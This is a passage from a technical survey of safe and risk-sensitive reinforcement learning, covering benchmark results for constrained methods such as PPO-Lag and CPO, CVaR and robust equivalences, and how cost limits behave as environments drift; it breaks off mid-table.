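In November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents respect constraints during training. The tasks exposed weaknesses in CPO. When Ji and colleagues later reran OpenAI's original code on four navigation tasks, CPO's cost was 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit. PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of the standard algorithm PPO, stayed within the limit on all four but earned less reward. Achiam, who had worked on both CPO and Safety Gym, later helped develop the PID version of the Lagrangian method.

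Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark Ji and colleagues released in 2023, extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. The table gives some of their results. Rewards are relative to PPO without a cost limit, and costs are multiples of the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation.

| Task | PPO, no limit: reward / cost | PPO-Lag: reward / cost | CPO: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple "Point" robot reaches goals | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
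| Car reaches goals | 1.00 / 2.38 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.78 / 1.63 |
| Race car presses buttons | 1.00 / 13.73 | −0.01 / 1.94 | 0.00 / 2.44 |
| Ant runs under a speed limit | 1.00 / 38.33 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.52 / 0.56 |

The race car earned almost no reward and incurred about twice the permitted cost. Across all 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lag exceeded the cost limit on 6 and CPO on 12. The eight constrained methods together exceeded the limit in 87 of 160 cases. Speed limits were easier to keep, with 4 violations in 48 cases, although the paper's text reports none.

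Results depend on the implementation as well as the method. On the Point robot's goal task, PPO-Lag's cost was 1.50 times the limit with Ji and colleagues' code and 0.77 times with OpenAI's. Some of this difference may be due to chance. Tomilin and colleagues found that with three training runs, the 95% confidence interval for a final score extends on average about 40% either side of the mean.

Their CRAX benchmark runs much faster than Safety-Gymnasium, so they could train each method ten times, for 500 million steps each time. They compared seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a limit of 25. The table includes PPO-Lag, FOCOPS (a relative of CPO), and P3O, which increases a penalty while the agent exceeds its limit.

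| Task and level | PPO, no limit: reward / cost | PPO-Lag: reward / cost | FOCOPS: reward / cost | P3O: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals, level 1 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 37.2 / 25.1 | 33.6 / 25.2 |
| Reach goals, level 3 | 25.7 / 192.7 | 7.0 / 18.8 | 63.6 / 26.6 | 56.0 / 23.5 |
| Push a block, level 3 | 49.5 / 461.3 | 5.8 / 24.9 | 40.8 / 24.3 | 13.9 / 25.6 |
| Humanoid speed limit, level 1 | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 228 / 3.1 | 1,626 / 19.3 |
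| Walk with four of six feet raised, level 3 | 15.6 / 135.9 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.4 |

The seven methods exceeded the cost limit in 57 of 168 cases, or about a third. PPO-Lag exceeded it only once, with a cost of 25.3. The PID version exceeded it five times, but never by more than 1.5. These are minor failures, and all the constrained methods in the table had far lower costs than PPO. However, other methods exceeded the limit by wide margins, including one that adds a safety budget to the agent's state and met the limit in only a quarter of cases.

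These are average costs, so even a method that meets the limit could exceed it in many individual runs. The same is true of results on Safety-Gymnasium. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this benchmark was designed around budgets for expected total cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims for the stronger standard of almost never incurring a cost. It sets the limit to 0 and reports the probability of a safe run alongside the reward.

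Final scores also don't show violations during training. On the humanoid task in the table, PPO-Lag, its PID version and P3O all finished within the limit but exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was more than 25, so its typical cost was over twice the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it tested struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit.

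Less precise observations make safe reinforcement learning harder. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the robots' numerical readings with camera images, agents earned less reward and had more trouble keeping to the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without a limit.

Neither benchmark is much use for judging shields or barrier functions, because the methods tested don't use a model of the robot. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a better test of shields and barrier functions. It gives each method access to the equations of motion and can then disturb the robot's controls, sensors and mass, which shows what happens when the equations are wrong.

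### Whether limits make agents too cautious

Critics of safe reinforcement learning argue that limits stop agents from exploring and make their policies too cautious. Results from the task of walking with four feet raised support this, since every method that stayed within the limit earned almost no reward. Gu, Yang and colleagues also warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that setting the limit to zero can ruin the reward. Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening PPO-Lag's limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained.

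Their measurements also suggest a trade-off between learning speed and safety during training. They scored each method by its average reward over the whole of training, relative to the best final reward, so a method that learns early scores higher. P3O scored 0.59, PPO-Lag 0.51 and the PID version 0.48. P3O also had the largest violations during training on seven of the eight tasks. On every task where PPO-Lag or the PID version violated the limit, the PID version violated it less. This is only a correlation among a few methods, but it fits García and Fernández's argument that an agent learns faster if it accepts more risk.

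Other results show that a cost limit need not reduce reward much. At level 1 of the goal task, PPO-Lag reduced cost by three-quarters and reward by only 6%. At level 3, P3O stayed within the limit and earned more than twice the reward of PPO, which had no limit.

Poor tuning can make a constrained agent look overcautious. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far each update could change the policy, the reward for pushing a block at level 1 rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81 for three constrained methods, while the cost stayed near 25. Unconstrained PPO had earned 64.5 with the original setting, so comparing only the untuned agents would have suggested that the cost limit caused a loss of reward that came mostly from the optimiser.

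Letting the agent learn the task before imposing the limit can help. On a walking task with hazards on the path, agents that started from an unconstrained policy made better use of their safety budget than agents trained with the limit throughout. On a robot-arm task, however, all but one of the methods that started this way exceeded the limit at the end of training. The approach is also suitable only for a simulator, because the limit isn't applied during the first half of training.

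Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that enforcing constraints during training need not reduce the final return. They modify PPO so that its policies follow a path through the interior of the permitted region, and report better performance and tighter constraint enforcement than existing methods of the same type.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims that an agent trained behind a safety filter, such as a shield, eventually performs as well as one trained directly under the same hard constraints. If so, the filter itself does not reduce long-run performance, though the rule it enforces still can. For example, a shield designed on the assumption that any move could use 2 units of charge will keep the can-collecting robot close to its charger even if moves almost always use 1.

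## When one objective can stand in for another

The four objectives led to four different choices in the earlier table, but under certain conditions one objective is mathematically equivalent to another. Engineers can then use an algorithm built for one to solve the other. The four policies show what happens when these easily overlooked conditions do not hold.

### CVaR as a worst case

Suppose an imaginary adversary may multiply the nominal probability of any outcome by at most 10, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. For policy A, the adversary raises the probability of −100 from 5% to 50%. That leaves 50% for the return of 100, so the mean is 0. For policies B, C and D, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad outcome from 10% to 100%, which gives means of 40, 20 and 10. These four numbers are the policies' CVaRs at 10%. As a formula, the worst-case form of CVaR mentioned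 earlier is

CVaR_α(G) = the minimum of E_Q[G] over all distributions Q with Q(x) ≤ P(x)/α for every outcome x

Here P is the nominal distribution and Q is the one the adversary picks. Maximising CVaR therefore also solves a robust problem in which 1/α limits how wrong the nominal probabilities can be.

Grand-Clément notes that every coherent risk measure is the lowest mean over some set of distributions. For entropic value-at-risk, the set contains every distribution Q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution P is at most −log α. At α = 10%, the worst distribution in the set raises the probability of policy A's bad outcome to about 89%, so A scores −77, while B still scores 40. Ordinary value-at-risk is not coherent and cannot be written this way.

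Entropic risk has a related form in which the adversary may pick any distribution but pays for departing from the nominal one:

entropic risk = the minimum over Q of E_Q[G] + KL(Q‖P)/β

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) when outcomes follow Q. It is zero if Q equals P. With β = 0.01, the adversary's best move against policy A is to raise the probability of −100 from 5% to 28%. The mean drops to 44.0 and the divergence penalty is 28.3. Their sum, 72.3, is the entropic risk given earlier. A larger β reduces the penalty for a given departure from P, so the adversary shifts the probabilities further.

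### Sharing the budget along a run

The same idea works for a run with many steps, as Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. Let δ₁ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of the first transition, δ₂ the factor for the second, and so on. The adversary must satisfy

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

for every possible run. For a fixed policy, the lowest mean return the adversary can achieve is then exactly the static CVaR at level α.

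The proof uses the fact that the probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of the factors is the factor for the whole run. Limiting that product to 1/α gives the same set of distributions over runs as in the formula for CVaR. Grand-Clément adds that the adversary's transition probabilities generally have to depend on the run's history, not just the current state.

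For example, the delivery robot from the section on risk measures makes ten deliveries a day, each worth 10 points and with a 10% chance of failing. The adversary could use its whole budget of 10 to make the first delivery fail for certain. The other nine would still each have a 10% chance of failing, so the mean would be 81 points. By spreading the budget over the day, the adversary can lower the mean to about 72, which is the static CVaR at 10%.

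An ordinary rectangular set renews the adversary's budget at every step, so the adversary can make every delivery fail. This gives a value of 0, the same as the dynamic CVaR. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami (2012) with showing that risk measures applied step by step are equivalent to robust problems with rectangular sets.

Dynamic risk can also depend on when the agent learns something, even if the distribution of returns stays the same. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for a job unless both a part and its backup fail, in which case it earns 0. Each fails independently with a probability of 10%, so the agent earns 0 in 1% of runs. If it learns only the final result, its CVaR at 10% is 90. If it first learns whether the part has failed and then whether the backup has, the dynamic CVaR is 0, because the calculation counts only the worst 10% of outcomes at each stage, which are the part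 failing and then the backup failing. According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general assumptions only entropic risk, including its limits of the mean and the worst possible outcome, avoids this problem while still allowing step-by-step calculation.

### Where the equivalence stops

CVaR protects against a different model only if that model is within the adversary's budget. The next table compares the nominal and shifted models from the earlier example.

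| Policy | Probability of the bad outcome, nominal → shifted | Factor the adversary needs | CVaR level that gives the shifted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100: 5% → 25% | 5 | 20% |
| B | −50: 0% → 50% | No factor is enough | None |
| C | 20: 10% → 20% | 2 | 50% |
| D | 10: 10% → 30% | 3 | 33% |

With a budget of 10, the adversary can do more damage to A, C and D than the shifted model does. But no budget lets it make B's return of −50 possible, because the nominal model gives that return zero probability. Godbout and Durand (2025) state this limit in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. CVaR at 10% is therefore more cautious than the robust objective about A, C and D, but it does not account for the main danger of B, the policy it selects.

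CVaR can still help with errors that the theorem does not cover. Chow and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a map with 80 obstacles, where 5% of its moves went in a random direction. They trained one policy to minimise expected cost and another to minimise CVaR at 11%, then tested both on maps in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved by one cell. The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. The CVaR policy's successful runs had about 4% higher cost on average.

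A moved obstacle causes collisions in places where the nominal map rules them out, so the equivalence does not explain this result. More likely, a route that keeps its distance from obstacles also tolerates small errors in their positions. Keeping that distance would not protect against a new obstacle in the middle of the route.

This experiment used the shortcut that Hau and colleagues later showed can return an inferior policy. The equivalence still holds, because it concerns a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues had also claimed that their algorithm finds the best policy for all levels of α at once. Godbout and Durand prove that for some problems, no single policy of the kind the algorithm searches for is optimal at every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

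### Constraints as penalties

An operator can also try to replace a limit on incidents with a penalty of λ points per incident. A policy's score is then its nominal mean minus λ times its incident rate.

| Penalty λ | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 76 | 65 | 55 | A |
| 300 | 75 | 70 | 56 | 53.5 | A |
| 1,000 | 40 | 56 | 35 | 50 | B |
| 2,000 | −10 | 36 | 5 | 45 | D |

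Policy A earns 14 points more than B but has 0.03 more incidents per run, so the two tie at λ = 14/0.03, or about 467. Policies B and D tie at λ = 21/0.015 = 1,400. The operator chooses A when λ is below 467, B when it is between 467 and 1,400, and D when it is higher. The operator never chooses C, because B has a higher mean and fewer incidents.

With these four policies, and no mixing, a suitable penalty can reproduce the choice under any limit that at least one policy meets. This would no longer hold if there were a fifth policy, E, with a mean of 60 and an incident rate of 1%. Under a limit of 1%, the operator should choose E over D. But E scores higher than B only if λ is above 1,600, and higher than D only if λ is below 1,000, so no penalty leads to E. *Vulcan* (2018), a paper on planning with limits on the probability of failure, gives a similar example with three actions. One is best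 for penalties below 125 and another for penalties above 125, while the third, which is optimal under the limit, is never best.

### Meeting an average limit with a mixture

Policy E loses because a mixture of B and D would do better. So far the operator has had to deploy a single policy. Suppose instead that the operator may draw a policy at random before each run, using B one third of the time and D two thirds. The incident rate is then

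1/3 × 2% + 2/3 × 0.5% = 1%

and the mean is 1/3 × 76 + 2/3 × 55 = 62. The mixture exactly meets the limit of 1% and earns 7 points more than D.

The mixture uses B in one third of runs, which is the gap between the limit and D's incident rate (0.5 percentage points) divided by the gap between B's and D's rates (1.5 points). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same kind of mixture in a proof, combining a safe class of policies with one that earns more reward but breaks the limit.

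No penalty per incident makes this mixture the only optimum. At λ = 1,400 it scores 48, but so do B and D on their own, so an optimiser could return B, which has twice the permitted incident rate. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that this can happen with any fixed weights. In its monitoring example, one choice of weights gives the agent the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the constraints.

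Another option is to penalise only the amount by which the average incident rate exceeds the limit. If the penalty is proportional to the excess, any penalty above 14 points per percentage point makes the mixture the best choice, because moving from D towards B earns 14 points per percentage point of incidents. If the penalty is k times the square of the excess, the best mixture exceeds the limit by 7/k percentage points. The incident rate is 1.1% with k = 70 and 1.01% with k = 700, but no finite k brings it down to 1%. *CSPO* (2026) states that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that only certain penalties with a kink can match it at a finite value. It also warns that large coefficients make training noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

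The mixture is the best solution to the problem as stated, but the person who set the limit may not have intended it. A third of the runs have an incident risk of 2%, twice the limit. If the same customer gets a new draw every day, that customer's risk averages 1%. If each run serves a different customer, the operator exposes a third of them to the 2% risk to increase total earnings. The same can happen without a random draw if a single policy takes more risk in some starting states than in others.

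To rule this out, an operator must apply the limit to each policy that might be drawn, which makes D the choice again and gives up 7 points. A stricter alternative is to limit the cost of each run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises every run that exceeds its limit. Depending on the penalty's form, this reproduces a limit on the VaR or CVaR of the cost. An infinite penalty rules out any policy that could exceed the limit, which in the example excludes all four policies.

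### Keeping risk and ignorance apart

CVaR can represent either a preference about risk or doubt about the model, so a designer might use it for both. Rigter's (2022) thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, develops such an approach. The agent starts with probabilities for the possible models, updates them as it acts, and maximises the CVaR of the return, taking into account both uncertainty about which model is correct and randomness within each model.

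In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) argue for measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately. They accept that the two can be merged but consider the result harder to interpret. Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the true distribution of incomes. Merging the uncertainties gives the average income of the poorest 5% in a blend of all the candidate distributions, which may not match any real population. With separate measures, the policymaker can calculate this average under each distribution, then average the results over the worst half of the distributions.

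The two approaches can lead to different choices among the four policies. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the shifted model is true.

| Policy | CVaR at 10%, nominal model | CVaR at 10%, shifted model | CVaR at 10%, models merged | Average over the worst half of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 | −40 | −20 |
| B | 40 | −50 | −5 | 22 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

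The operator chooses C when the models are merged, but narrowly chooses B when using separate measures. B's merged score of −5 does not equal its CVaR in either model. With separate measures, the operator can see which setting led to the choice, and can switch to C by being more cautious about the model without changing the attitude to chance. Separate measures are not automatically safer, since here they lead to B, which does badly if the shifted model is true.

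The two settings may also need to change at different times. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent should be more robust when data are scarce and less conservative as they accumulate. This argument applies to uncertainty about the model. Petrik's farmer has less need to guard against surprising pests after ten seasons of data, but a failed harvest is as ruinous as before. If a single α controls both settings, raising it because the farmer knows more also makes the farmer accept more weather risk.

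Combining robustness with risk sensitivity is harder than using either alone. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that robust methods typically rely on Bellman equations, which many risk objectives do not satisfy, so a designer cannot simply combine a robust method with an arbitrary risk measure.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a policy by calculating a risk measure of its return under each model and taking the worst value. With CVaR at 10%, the four policies would score −100, −50, 20 and 10, so the operator would choose C. For rectangular sets defined by finitely many extreme models, Latha and colleagues prove that these problems can be converted into two-player games with the same distribution of returns, up to a constant scale factor on the returns. The conversion works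 for the mean, mean-variance, CVaR and entropic risk. However, when the agent sees the full state and the objective is the total or long-run average reward, the problems are at least as hard as a class of games for which no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even for the mean, so the risk measure is not the only source of difficulty.

### Who sets the number, and in which units

These equivalences let engineers reuse algorithms. A program that solves rectangular robust problems can also optimise dynamic CVaR, and standard reinforcement learning software can handle a cost limit if a separate procedure adjusts the penalty. But someone still has to choose a parameter, and which one depends on how the problem is formulated, such as a cost limit in the constrained version or a penalty weight in the penalised version.

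| Setting | Unit | If every return is multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR level α | Share of runs | No change |
| Entropic parameter β | Per point | Divide by 100 |
| Uncertainty set U | A list or range of models | No change |
| Penalty λ | Points per incident | Multiply by 100 |
| Limit d | Incidents per run | No change |

Different people are also needed to set these numbers. Engineers can estimate how wrong their probabilities might be, and a factor of 5 would suggest an α of 20%. The owner of the system knows how bad a run the business can survive, which might suggest an α of 1%. Either number can be used in the formula for CVaR, which gives no basis for choosing between them. A regulator can set a limit of 1% without knowing what a point is worth, but needs to know that to interpret a penalty of 1,400 points.

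A conversion between two settings is also valid only for the policies available at the time. Suppose the operator replaces the 1% limit with a penalty of 1,500 points, which leads to policy D. Engineers then raise policy B's mean from 76 to 86 without changing its incident rate. With the penalty, B now scores 56 and D scores 47.5, so the operator switches to B and the incident rate rises from 0.5% to 2%. Under the original limit, and without mixing, the operator would have stayed with D.

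## What each objective assumes about a changing environment

The environment can change after deployment, just as the available policies can. A robust guarantee covers only changes inside the uncertainty set, and researchers have adapted the risk-neutral, risk-sensitive and safe objectives to changing environments. The common summary that robust reinforcement learning handles such changes and the other objectives do not is therefore wrong, though Hosni and Asuai's review leans towards it.

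It helps to separate four situations:

- **Known and fixed:** the rules of chess.
- **Unknown but fixed:** one patient's metabolism, which the agent cannot observe directly.
- **Drifting or switching:** a financial market, which may change gradually or overnight.
- **Responding to the agent:** an opponent who studies the agent's play, or drivers who react to a self-driving car.

A designer can calculate a policy's expected return, CVaR, worst case or average cost before deployment. The table shows when those figures remain valid if the agent then stops learning.

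| Situation | Expected return and CVaR | Worst case over a set | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and fixed | Valid | Valid, but the set is unnecessary | Valid |
| Unknown but fixed | Valid if the nominal model is right | Valid if the true model is in the set, though a policy that learns may do better | Valid if the nominal model is right |
| Drifting or switching | Out of date after a change | Valid for a rectangular set while every change stays inside it | Out of date after a change |
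| Responding to the agent | Valid for the responses in the nominal model | Valid if the set includes every response | Valid for the responses in the nominal model |

### Figures that go out of date

The four policies in the earlier table show how large the errors can be. Suppose each operator deploys a policy based on its figures, and the environment then changes from the nominal model to the shifted one.

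| Objective | Policy | Figure at deployment | Figure after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | A | Mean of 90 | Mean of 50 |
| CVaR at 10% | B | CVaR of 40 | CVaR of −50 |
| Robust | C | Mean of at least 60 | Mean of 60 |
| Incidents in at most 1% of runs | D | Incident rate of 0.5% | Incident rate of 2% |

Policy D now has twice the permitted number of incidents, although the policy has not changed. Policy C's robust guarantee still holds only because the operator included the shifted model in the set. If the probability of C's bad outcome were 40% instead of 20%, its mean would drop to 50 and the guarantee would fail too.

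How much change a safety limit can tolerate depends on how sensitive the policy is. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for environments that vary smoothly with some measurable context, such as temperature:

new violation probability ≤ old violation probability + L × δ

Here δ is the size of the change in context and L is the policy's sensitivity to it. For policy D, let δ be 0 in the nominal model and 1 in the shifted one, with mixtures of the two in between. L is then 1.5 percentage points, and the incident rate passes 1% at δ = 1/3. L is hard to estimate because doing so requires data from the changed conditions or a simulator that reproduces them.

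A shield built from a formal model can be less fragile because it does not use probabilities. The shield that keeps the can-collecting robot near its charger works whether moves use 2 units of charge 1% or 90% of the time, but it fails if a move starts to use 3 units.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested how well average limits carry over to new conditions. They used eight safe algorithms to train policies on simulated diabetes patients, then tested the policies on patients not used in training. Policies that had met their constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on the new patients, across diabetes types, age groups and algorithm families.

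Kwon and colleagues then added a different kind of shield, which uses a learned model to predict how each candidate action would affect the patient's blood glucose. It adapts the model to each patient's data and makes actions less likely if their predicted effects are dangerous. With the shield, the time patients spent in the target range rose by 13–14% for PPO-Lag and CPO, without retraining the policies. Because the shield depends on learned predictions and only discourages dangerous actions, it does not offer the guarantee of a shield built from a correct formal model.

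### Learning an unknown that stays fixed

An agent can learn about a patient's metabolism if it differs between patients but stays the same for each one. A policy that always prepares for the worst case gives up the benefit of this learning.

Suppose a patient is either a fast or a slow metaboliser, and a program recommends a dose at each of two visits. A high dose is worth 10 points for a fast metaboliser and 0 for a slow one, and a low dose is worth the reverse. A medium dose is worth 6 for both. A blood test after the first visit reveals the type.

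| Plan | Worst case if the type is fixed | Worst case if the type can change between visits |
|---|---|---|
| Medium dose at both visits | 12 | 12 |
| Medium dose, then the dose that suits the test result | 16 | 6 |

If the type is fixed, the plan that uses the test earns 4 more points for every patient. But a robust method with a rectangular set lets the adversary choose the type separately at each visit, so it optimizes for the last column and recommends the medium dose twice.

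The better plan depends on how likely the type is to change. If it changes with probability q, the matched dose at the second visit is worth 10(1 − q) on average, which is more than 6 when q is below 40%. An old measurement can therefore still be useful in an environment that changes slowly.

Learning the patient's type also loses few points in this example. If there were no blood test and a mismatched dose were worth −20 instead of 0, the program could discover the type by choosing a high or low dose at random, but it would earn an average of −5 at the first visit and 10 at the second. The total of 5 is well below the 12 points from two medium doses.

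### Models drawn once and models redrawn at every step

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown model as a random draw. In the static case, the model is drawn once and applies forever, while in the resampled case a new model is drawn at every step. The difference affects the value of a policy and how hard it is to find a good one.

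In their example, an agent earns 1 point per step until it reaches a final state. At each step it avoids that state with probability X, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 2.56 if X is drawn once and 1.82 if it is redrawn at every step. The average X is 0.5 in both cases, but a high X that stays fixed can produce a very long run. The ordinary Bellman equation with X set to 0.5 gives 1.82, which is wrong if X is fixed.

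Benyamine and colleagues then ask which attitudes to an unknown model allow step-by-step planning. They average over chance within each model and apply a risk measure only to the uncertainty about the model. They consider measures that depend only on the distribution of the return and never give a lower score to a return that is at least as high in every case. If the model is fixed, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation over the original states. If the model is redrawn at every step, the average does too. CVaR, VaR and entropic risk don't satisfy such an equation in either setting.

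This gives the worst case a computational advantage, but does not show that it is what the designer wants. The result also does not rule out other methods, such as adding information about the past to the state. A designer who treats a fixed unknown as if it were resampled, because the calculation is easier, solves a different problem. Maximising the average return over several fixed models is NP-hard in general, while the resampled version can be solved efficiently.

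Grand-Clément considers an adversary that can switch to another model in a rectangular set at every step, after seeing the agent's state. If the set includes all mixtures of its models, the best policy and its worst case are the same as for an adversary that must choose one model forever. The robust guarantee therefore covers any sequence of changes inside the set. The agent can't improve its worst case by remembering what it has seen, because the model may be different at the next step.

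The less cautious, non-rectangular sets may not give this protection. In the office with two wings, a set that used the same p all day guaranteed the robot 10 points. But if someone moves the crate at noon into the wing the robot has already searched, the robot finds nothing.

Grand-Clément gives another example, in which an agent earns a point each time it stays in the same state. One model always sends it to state 1 and the other to state 2. With γ = 0.9 and starting in state 1, the agent earns at least about 5 points if one model, or a fixed mixture of the two, applies throughout, but it can earn nothing if the models alternate.

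### Forgetting old data

An agent in a drifting environment can keep learning, but its older data become misleading. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) lists the usual remedies: restarting the agent's estimates at regular intervals, using only a sliding window of recent data, or giving older data less weight.

Theorists measure the total change with a variation budget, B. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Jin and Lavaei, 2022) defines B as the sum of the largest changes in rewards and transition probabilities from each run to the next. Suppose the probability that the can-collecting robot's battery stays high after a search falls from 0.8 to 0.5. This adds 0.6 to B for each step of a run, because the probabilities of both outcomes change by 0.3. The total is the same whether the fall happens all at once or in many small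 stages. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes covering both slow and abrupt changes as the main advantage of a variation budget.

The usual measure of performance is dynamic regret, the total gap between the agent's expected return and that of the best policy for each run's actual environment. A rough calculation shows how it depends on B. Suppose the agent makes M runs and restarts its estimates every W runs. Leaving out constants:

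- Sampling error is about 1/√W, because each estimate uses at most W runs.
- Error from old data is about W × B/M, the amount by which the environment changes between restarts.

With 1,000 runs and B = 1, the two errors are both 0.1 at W = 100, and the regret is on the order of 0.1 per run, or 100 in total. If B is 8, the best interval shortens to 25 runs, both errors are 0.2 and the total regret is about 200. Total regret grows as M^(2/3) × B^(1/3). If the environment changes at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to M, so the regret per run doesn't shrink as the agent keeps learning.

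Ding and colleagues prove a bound of this form for entropic risk, so risk-sensitive learning does not have to assume a stationary environment. But their bound also includes the factor exp(|β|H), where H is the number of steps in a run and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 2.7 for runs of 10 steps and 22,000 for runs of 100 steps. The minimum regret also grows exponentially in |β|H, as does the amount of data needed to learn with entropic risk in a fixed environment.

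Ding and colleagues show that designers who know B in advance can choose the restart schedule without considering the level of risk aversion. Designers rarely know B, however, and without it the agent has to detect changes from its own results, using a detector whose design depends on β.

Regular restarts require repeated exploration, a practical drawback that these formulas don't make obvious. To relearn the environment, Ding and colleagues' algorithms give a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried since the last restart. This exploration is acceptable in a program that recommends films, but may not be in one that controls a vehicle.

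### Cost limits in a drifting environment

In a constrained MDP, a change can increase costs as well as reduce rewards. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) bounds the regret and the total violation in environments with a linear structure when B is unknown. Over K runs, both grow at most as K^(7/8) × B^(1/4). For a fixed B, halving the bound on the average violation per run takes 256 times as many runs. A second method in the paper improves K^(7/8) to K^(3/4), which reduces that factor to 16. The paper also shows how to bring the total violation to zero, given enough runs.

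The total violation can be zero even when some runs are unsafe, because safe runs can cancel unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is 1% and the incident rate alternates between 0% and 2%. The average is 1%, but half the runs exceed the limit. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) therefore uses "positive violation", which counts only the excesses. It studies bandits, which are decision problems without changing states, and describes an algorithm whose regret and positive violation over T rounds grow as √T + C, where C measures how much the rewards and constraints change. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) derives a similar bound on violations for MDPs.

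These bounds are useful only if C is small compared with T. *Truly Adapting* cites a 2009 proof that no algorithm can guarantee that both average regret and average violation shrink towards zero when constraints can change arbitrarily between rounds.

When a resource limit covers the whole period, even one change in the environment can greatly reduce the total reward. In an example adapted from *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022), a robot has enough spare parts for 50 jobs over 100 days and can do at most one job a day. Each job earns 10 points in the first 50 days. After that, each job will earn either 12 or 8 points, and the robot cannot predict which.

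If the robot does 25 or more jobs in the first half and the pay then rises, it earns at least 50 points less than if it had saved all its parts for the second half. If it does 25 or fewer and the pay falls, it earns at least 50 points less than if it had used all its parts in the first half. With twice as many days and parts, the unavoidable loss doubles to 100, although the pay still changes only once. Learning faster would not help, because the robot has to decide how many parts to use before the pay changes.

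The limit can also go out of date. A robot that obeys a speed limit chosen for a dry floor may still go too fast when the floor is wet. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes generating constraints from a forecast of the context, so that the agent can slow down before it reaches the wet floor, though how well this works depends on how accurate the forecast is.

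### Environments that respond to the agent

Methods for drifting environments usually assume that the agent doesn't cause the changes. But when the agent faces an opponent, its own policy may cause them. Dynamic regret is then misleading because it compares the agent with the policy that would have been best against the opponent's actual moves, and the opponent might have moved differently against that policy.

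The robust objective fits this situation better because its Bellman equation describes a game in which an adversary replies to each action. A robust policy's guarantee therefore holds even against an opponent who knows the policy in advance, as long as the uncertainty set includes every reply the opponent could make.

The value of a randomised policy also depends on what the opponent can see. In the earlier example of two corridors, a robot that tossed a coin earned 0.5 on average, whichever corridor held the reward. If someone can move the reward after seeing which corridor the robot enters, tossing a coin no longer helps. A designer who assumes that opponents cannot react in time may overestimate how well a randomised policy will perform.

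Most people around a robot are not trying to make it fail, so planning for their worst-case behaviour can make the robot far too cautious. A planner can instead predict their behaviour from recorded data, but *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that the planner's safety guarantee may no longer hold if other agents behave differently from those in the data. The robot can cause this difference itself. For example, pedestrians who learn that a robot always stops for them may start to walk in front of it.

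### Tests under disturbance

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with more than 60 tasks for testing agents under disturbance. The benchmark can add noise to an agent's observations, alter the agent's actions, or change the environment, for example by increasing the wind or lengthening a robot's legs. Gu and colleagues tested standard, robust and safe algorithms.

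| Type | Algorithms | Task | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PPO, SAC | Two-legged robot runs | Noise in observations or actions | Performance fell |
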